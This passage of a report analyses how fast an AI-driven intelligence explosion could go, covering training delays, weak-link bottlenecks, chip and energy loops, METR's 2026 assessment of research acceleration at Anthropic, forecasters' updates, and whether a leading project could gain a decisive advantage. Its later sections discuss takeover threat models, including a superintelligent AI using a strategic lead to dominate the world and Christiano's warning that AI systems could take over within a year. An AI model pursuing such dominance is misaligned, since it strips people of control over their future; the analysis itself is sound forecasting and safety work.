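The second answer comes from a spreadsheet in which AI takes over research abruptly, while training runs still last 100 days. With middling assumptions, software reaches infinity (the model's artificial end point) after 16 months instead of five. If runs start at 30 days, it takes ten months. Part of the delay occurs because half the computing power is set aside for retraining, which leaves less for research.

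The answers differ because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the second assumes that runs are still long when automation arrives. Retraining is therefore a more serious obstacle if the explosion starts suddenly. Forethought concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still took three months at the start.

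Developers can get around the delay by improving how a finished model uses tools, how efficiently it runs or how they fine-tune it, all without training a new one. The first calculation assumes that developers can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips. If they cannot, the delay could be much longer. Either way, training time is a strong argument against a takeoff of hours or days, the fastest of Bostrom's categories, but it does not rule out one that takes a year or two.

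### Tasks that still need people

AI might do most research tasks very well but a few poorly, such as judging which direction is worth pursuing. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks like these weak links, and he and Christopher Tonetti argue that they would slow a growth explosion. If every task is necessary, progress in the automated tasks soon makes the remaining ones the main constraint. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI laboratories. They find that computing power for AI workers would lose much of its value if the number of human staff did not grow too.

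A shortage of data could keep some of these links weak. Current systems need many examples to learn a job, and recording millions of them for every occupation might take years or decades. Forethought has looked for data bottlenecks strong enough to stop an explosion from accelerating and doubts that they exist, but Cunningham and colleagues list data among the inputs that could hold capabilities back.

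Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the weak-links argument into a model of AI research. He separates two kinds of progress that most earlier models combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In his model, both must improve fast enough for a software explosion, and more of one cannot make up for too little of the other.

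If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the work it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which holds up research. If only capability improves, AI can take on new tasks, but the company has to spread the same number of AI workers across more work.

In the model, human tasks limit research productivity to (1/h)^(1/(1−e)) times its level without AI, where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If only people can do a tenth of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, the limit is ten, as in the 100-day project. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 370, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly compensates for the scarce human work. At the same elasticity, it rises to roughly 130,000 if only 1% of tasks still need people. Weak links therefore constrain research severely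 if the human share stays fixed, but much less if it keeps shrinking.

Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to estimate how fast the remaining human work is shrinking. The horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, he finds that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human work about 11-fold, while an explosion requires it only to double. An 11-fold rise is about 3.45 doublings, so the capability return is 3.45.

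The efficiency return, which plays the same role as r in the simpler growth model, is only 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over the ranges in the published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

If he is right, the cost of running AI workers may be a tighter constraint than the jobs they cannot do, at least for software research. But the evidence is thin. His estimate of how much work lies in long tasks uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have a clear scope, which makes them easier to automate than the vaguer parts of research. A few tasks that are hard to automate could keep the human share from shrinking as fast as he assumes.

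The efficiency figure is even less certain. Tadepalli combines four estimates, the highest about thirteen times the lowest. The lowest comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but nearly all of it came from changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computing power. The gain that did not depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would have no further increases in scale, so if that finding applies to current methods, past progress greatly overstates what software could achieve alone.

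The model also leaves out chips for experiments, so a company could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still stall because it lacked the chips to test its ideas. But the model could instead underestimate the speed, because it excludes full automation and represents an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker.

Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker who wants to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. At his central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent a software explosion. At the top of his range, it would take a 60% reduction, so the 6% figure is of little use for planning until somebody measures efficiency better.

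### Physical experiments, energy and factories

An explosion that ran short of chips could continue if AI also improved the chips or built more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, each automating more of the economy than the one before. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it also does the research and design work of semiconductor companies. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

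They expect automation to proceed in that order. AI companies can observe their own work and generate data from it, whereas much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from one specialist to another. Chip research also depends on physical experiments, which an AI cannot speed up just by thinking faster. Chip production is probably last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

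| Explosion | Loops it uses | Slowest step | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms | training a model: months | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | algorithms and chip design | producing a new stock of chips: many months | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | algorithms, chip design and chip production | building chip factories: years | 10^23-fold |

The last column is cumulative. Chip technology adds a factor of about a million and chip production about 100,000, so each has less room for improvement than software. The ceiling rises because the later loops multiply the gains from earlier ones, and new hardware may allow further software improvements. Davidson and colleagues count a thousandfold increase in effective compute as a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software alone could provide about four such jumps.

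These limits are very rough. The software figure assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning, and that training could then improve until it is ten million times as efficient as the brain. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 10^6 to 10^16 for efficiency gains after AI takes over research. At the bottom of that range, a software explosion would stop after about two jumps, and further progress would have to wait for hardware.

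New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that producing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. A company could shorten the wait by giving more of the new chips to its largest training runs. Basic materials research can take much longer to produce results. Davidson and colleagues do not expect the slowest steps to set the overall pace, because faster improvements elsewhere would produce AI systems that help shorten them. This is plausible for design and planning, but less so for a test that must run for a fixed time.

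Energy limits how many chips can run and how much each can do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that energy captured on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production, and that capturing all the Sun's output would add a factor of a billion. Chips can also become more efficient until they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary irreversible computation requires. Energy therefore leaves a lot of room for growth in principle, but building the power supply is the nearer difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the things that may slow the growth of computing.

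Feedback is strongest in chip production because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If they also improve the design, output more than doubles. Scarcer raw materials would work against this, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Leaving aside regulation and war, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at 50% with software alone, about 75% with software and chip technology, and 90% when chip production is added too.

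*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats an industrial explosion, in which automated industry rapidly expands itself, as a separate stage from the explosion in AI research. The eventual speed of an industrial explosion is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues point out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day under good conditions, so physics does not rule out something that computes reproducing very fast. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that copies itself anywhere near that fast.

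They consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and accelerates again after industry has expanded. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the hardware delays before its own gains run out. In the first two, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large build-up of industry, which would give governments much more time to react than in the third.

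## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about the speed?

By late 2026 no developer had handed all of its research to AI, so nobody could yet observe the fully automated loop in the growth models. But AI was doing enough of the research for some feedback to appear in the results. The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and most of it is secret.

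### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

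The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of these rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

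The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or its earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

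A different curve also fits the data quite well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The distinction matters because a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead over the old trend, while a jump adds to it only once. A jump alone does not fit the data, so there is some acceleration with either curve.

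METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but calls this very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is about 1.7 times. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the public version does not include the evidence for this.

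Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders with a number and very little means of checking the explanation for it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

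Even with full access, METR's estimate could have been too high or too low. It could have been too high because AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate progress in messier work, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the estimate could also have been too low.

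METR also looked for the bottlenecks discussed in the previous section and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it has little confidence in this finding.

### Do METR and Anthropic disagree?

Anthropic had been more cautious about a doubling. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. (A system card is the document on capabilities and safety that a developer publishes with a model.) The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure, 1.9, is higher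 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three figures therefore look more like one estimate rising as newer models are included than like rival estimates.

Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that the doubling must be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its early November filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

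Anthropic could truthfully deny a sustained doubling due to AI while METR truthfully reports that progress has roughly doubled. METR compares recent progress with an average over 19 months, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than that average. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 also includes values on both sides of the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution is below a doubling. But the second condition does not require AI to account for the whole of a doubling, which supports Cotra's reading.

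METR disputes part of Anthropic's account of the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, published by KSL. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

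### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's staff give far higher figures than 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

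METR has good reason to distrust surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. In controlled trials, METR found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while later models appeared to speed them up, but in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) it cast doubt on whether the same trial method still works.

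Cotra shows that a twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a doubling for the company. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the rate of overall progress while compute grows at the same rate as before. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of two to three times.

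In the second step, Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, with an elasticity of 1. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which makes it four to nine times. The last step accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, so that the labour needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. She estimates that the required speed-up in labour reaches around ten times after several months, close to what the staff report.

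The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the weights are assumptions. If labour has a weight of only a third, as in one of the estimates from the previous section, the second step requires cubing instead of squaring, which gives eight to 27 times. Anthropic's earlier estimate was higher still. When its staff reported gains of about four times, it estimated that doubling progress would require gains roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that making researchers 40 times faster would do much more than double progress.

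METR's result bears on how far a limited supply of chips for experiments would slow software research. If labour and chips have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research on a fixed supply of chips. But even the more modest 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI would require software to improve slightly more than twice as fast. So the tightest versions of the chip bottleneck look wrong if METR's guess about the cause is right, though the result doesn't rule them out if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3.

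### How much can AI do without help?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does at different levels of autonomy. The company put the share that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness.

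The increase is striking, but the share of tasks doesn't measure how fast research goes. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of the researchers' time and Claude now does them instantly. If nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, for the same reason that the 100-day project in the previous section could speed up at most tenfold. Doubling the speed therefore requires help with the other 74% as well. Consistent with this, Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

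People are still better than AI at deciding what to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but acknowledges large gaps in its ability to choose goals. These gaps are examples of the weak links from the previous section.

OpenAI has published more detailed data on the success of agents (AI systems that carry out a job over many steps) in everyday research. People had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026). Such a success can save a researcher most of a day, but someone has to be available to step in.

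In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam bases his case against the forecasters on such data. He looks at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. For real work inside the companies, he finds a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

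On METR's benchmark tasks, the equivalent task length had reached four hours by early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters extend that trend using a rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five points on Epoch's capabilities index. This gives task lengths 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times the real figure for Google. Naam thinks *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario of a rapid takeoff, overestimates real task length by more than a hundredfold.

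Some of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. METR itself has become more guarded about its tests. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

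If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay the forecast dates by about five doublings, or a year or two on a trend that doubles every few months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could manage grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If real work keeps to that slower trend, the benchmark forecasts will be wrong about the rate of progress as well as the date.

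But Naam's data do not contradict METR's main finding. Sixteen minutes is the task length at which a researcher can mostly leave the AI alone, and someone who checks its work every quarter of an hour may still get much more done. Researchers probably also give models longer and vaguer jobs as they improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the help became more valuable. His figures are some evidence that full automation is further off than benchmarks suggest, but weaker evidence that AI has failed to speed up research.

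### Earlier accelerations and rising inputs

AI progress had already sped up before the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of task length began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

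Epoch AI links these changes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A better method found by people can therefore nearly double the pace of AI progress. Such an acceleration may last for years without feeding on itself, so the doubling at Anthropic is evidence of a feedback loop only to the extent that METR is right about the cause.

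The best public scores also show little sign of a second acceleration. An Epoch AI data insight of September 2026 puts their growth since September 2024 at a steady 14 points a year. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between that steady growth and the 1.9 for Anthropic. The difference may arise because Anthropic started behind and caught up, which Naam thinks accounts for much of its improvement. It may also arise because public scores lag, since the steepest part of METR's chart consists of models that Anthropic had not released.

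The two indices also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. That is sensible, although it means relying on an index whose contents the developer chooses.

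According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents.

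If Anthropic buys ten times as much AI labour and its research speeds up, both the spending and the AI caused the improvement. This hardly matters for the current pace, but it matters for predicting a software explosion, which would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. A feedback loop that depends on a growing budget could stop when investors stop adding money, and whoever controlled the money could slow it.

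### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

A doubled pace does not make the loop self-sustaining, as Burtsev's reproduction number shows. If Anthropic's researchers stayed 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate as ideas got harder to find. The gain from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that research effort used to double every year through hiring and new chips, with labour and chips weighted equally. For software to keep improving at three times its old rate, effort must grow eightfold a year. Hiring and chips still supply a doubling, so AI must supply the remaining factor of four. Since AI multiplies only labour, which has half the weight, the productivity gain per researcher must grow sixteenfold a year, or double every three months.

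Anthropic's staff reported that their gain had doubled within "a few months". Taken at face value, this is close to what the example requires, so the loop could be near the point where it sustains its own pace, though not clearly past it. But this conclusion depends on Slack polls, and if the gain really doubled every six months, it would grow only fourfold a year and the pace would decline. Cunningham and colleagues' warning about human staff also applies, because the gain can keep doubling only if AI takes over more of the judgement that people still provide.

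Telling the two cases apart would take a series of measurements. METR fitted one straight line to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, which measures the average change in pace but cannot show whether the pace is still rising. If the slope steepened again during 2027 without a matching rise in spending, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger than it is now. If the slope stayed at 29 points a year, AI's growing contribution would only be offsetting harder problems.

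### How forecasters moved in November 2026

METR's report changed some forecasts almost at once. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had published its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group's, then gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

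On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group named METR's report as the largest single influence.

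They used several methods, and most of the dates fall within about a year of one another:

| What the method extends into the future | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's index of automated research | late 2027 |
| The rising speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
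| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share much of their data. METR's estimate, the staff's reports and the automation index all come from Anthropic. The February date also treats METR's guess as an observation. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Such a strong conflict between a model and a noisy measurement is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, particularly since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3.

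The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. The simpler extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, an omission that would make their dates too late. They also assume that AI will automate the remaining human tasks at the same rate as the earlier ones, and Naam's data from real work give a reason to doubt this.

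Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expected very rapid progress soon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Mowshowitz thought that forecasters were right to move towards earlier dates, but worried that some were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

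## Would a fast explosion produce a singleton, and would it come in time to set the pace?

If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, more than one company may be close to building one. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a single project could still end up without rivals if the explosion was fast enough.

### Bostrom's argument from speed

The argument is that a takeoff is more likely to produce a singleton if it is shorter than the leading project's lead over its rivals. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his figure for this lead, which was a few months to a few years in some historical cases. A takeoff of days or weeks would therefore probably end before a second project began its own, leaving one project with the only superintelligence. A takeoff of decades would give rivals plenty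 of time to catch up. A takeoff of months or a few years would be about as long as the lead, so either outcome would be possible.

A project that pulled far enough ahead would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. It could then form a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up.

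An actor with the advantage might not use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would be more likely to do so than a group of people. One member of the reading group linked this to people's aversion to risk. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, but an AI without that aversion might accept it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to produce several leading powers. A company that had developed human-level AI commercially would probably license copies for many uses, and its competitors would have time to catch up.

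### What acceleration does to a four-month lead

Even if a second project starts its takeoff before the first has finished, the leader may end up far ahead. The growth model from earlier in the report shows why. The table gives the leader's software efficiency as a multiple of the follower's when both projects follow the same path but the follower starts four months later.

| Time since the leader started | Slowing growth (r = 0.5) | Steady growth at 1 a year | Accelerating growth (r = 2) |
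|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 19 |

The last column uses the path S = (1 − t/2)^(−2). The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader. But the leader progresses faster and faster, so the same delay becomes a much larger gap in capability.

The path reaches infinity after two years, which no real project could do. If gains feed back into research only every six months, the gap opens more slowly, and a follower one cycle behind trails by a factor of 2 after two years, 3.3 after three and 11 after four. If the leader eventually reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it four months later and the gap closes. The lead would then be temporary unless the leader had used it to hold the follower back.

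The example also assumes that both projects have the same number of chips. If the follower instead had twice as many, and twice the chips meant twice the growth rate, it would overtake the leader eight months after the leader started and four months after its own start. A short head start therefore matters much less than a large difference in computing power, at least early on.

By METR's figures, Anthropic gained about five points every four months on its own capability index before October 2025, and has gained nearly ten every four months since. A rival following the same curve four months later would now trail by almost twice as many points as before. But public scores leave out unreleased models, so outsiders cannot use them to measure the gap between the leading developers. And if Naam is right that Anthropic started behind and caught up, a front-runner's lead need not grow.

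### Do the gains stay inside one project?

A leader pulls away only if its discoveries speed up its own work more than everyone else's. Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a long exchange of blog posts that includes *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008).

Yudkowsky accepted that most technologies do not let one group get far ahead of the rest of the world. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped to use computers to make people better at designing computers. Suppose an inventor makes his own staff 50% more productive, but they produce only 1% of the progress they depend on. Total progress then rises by only 0.5%, which is easily hidden by ordinary variation. The inventor's tools don't improve the chips, electricity and ideas he still needs from outside.

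He expected this to change as projects took over more of the processes they rely on. A sufficiently advanced factory could make its own parts, and a team of uploads could do its own research. If those uploads ran 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes would give them about a year of extra thinking time. They might use the year to find further improvements, which would widen the lead.

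Yudkowsky distinguished technologies by how well sharing discoveries could keep competitors level. With some, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, secrecy would let one competitor dominate, but sharing prevents it. There may also be technologies with "upward cliffs", where one more discovery lets somebody take over even if everyone had shared their work until then. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second group, and that AI had cliffs.

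Hanson replied that futurists habitually underestimate how much any group depends on the rest of the world. New technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He thought that AI would need an enormous amount of accumulated human knowledge, so a clever design in one laboratory would not be enough. He found it hardest to accept Yudkowsky's timescale, in which an AI goes from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week. That is much shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time others need to react.

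In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), Hanson still called it quite unlikely that one team would find a design powerful enough to take the team from tiny to dominating the world within a few weeks.

Hanson was right about the accumulated knowledge. Developers train today's systems on vast collections of human writing, and the leading companies are huge organisations that buy their chips from outside, much as Engelbart would have done. But his argument is less reassuring about the next stage, because a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would depend mainly on a company's internal research. Companies keep valuable methods to themselves, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

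Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump. He reasoned that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI made history run ten to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should then be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had made an important mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 12 secret ideas is a year ahead if its rivals find one idea a month, but only about five weeks ahead once they find ten a month.

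Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The projects in the table behave this way because each accelerates through its own work. If 90% of the acceleration comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

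In his corrected argument, the leader's share of total progress is crucial. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. This estimate is not a result of his model, but a company's share of research is more useful to measure than the number of months between two product launches.

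Secrecy could also weaken the leader. In Burtsev's example, two laboratories each need the other's improvements to sustain an explosion. If they stopped sharing, the leading laboratory would protect its lead, but the acceleration that made the lead valuable would end.

### Theft, copying and open models

A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's work. Software is much easier to copy than a factory, and a rival that steals a model gets the results of the leader's research without having to do it.

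In the accelerating example, the leader is 19 times ahead after 1.9 years. If the follower then stole a month-old copy of the leader's system and could run it on equally good hardware, it would be one month behind instead of four, and the leader would be only about 3.4 times ahead. One theft could therefore undo most of the advantage, though a month would still be a large lead by that stage.

Bostrom suggested that even a team watching its rival closely might need months to change its approach. In Grace's reading group, one reader asked why the team could not run the rival's code as soon as it noticed what was happening. Another answered that the team might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that code written for one set of computers might not suit another. During a fast explosion, even ordinary delays like these could decide the outcome.

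Kokotajlo thought that theft would do less to equalise competitors during an AI takeoff than it did among the powers of the industrial era. Spies then had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy. In a takeoff, one company could hold the important ideas, and spies might have only months to steal them. Stealing would probably get faster too, since AI can help with hacking, but recruiting an employee or placing an agent in a company still takes time.

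Models that anyone can download have a similar effect to theft, but with a lag. If the best of them were a year behind the leader on the same accelerating path, the leader would be ahead by a factor of four after one year, nine after 18 months and 121 after 1.9 years. Open models that stay a fixed time behind therefore do little to prevent concentration once progress is fast. The lag might also grow, because the owner of an open model could stop releasing its successors.

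Unlike theft, open release makes a model available to everyone at once. This makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead of everyone else, and also harder for any later authority to find all the groups that could continue the research.

### From a capability lead to dominance

Paul Christiano thinks advocates of the singleton argument have to explain why AI would differ from other technologies. In a guest reply that Grace published, he points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, through a country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless its advantage outweighs its small size. Such a group usually does better by selling or leasing the technology, since it can then be used much more widely.

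He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its work would then be worth about ten trillion dollars at the old prices, still a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold improvement would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He considers a 10,000-fold jump conceivable but unlikely.

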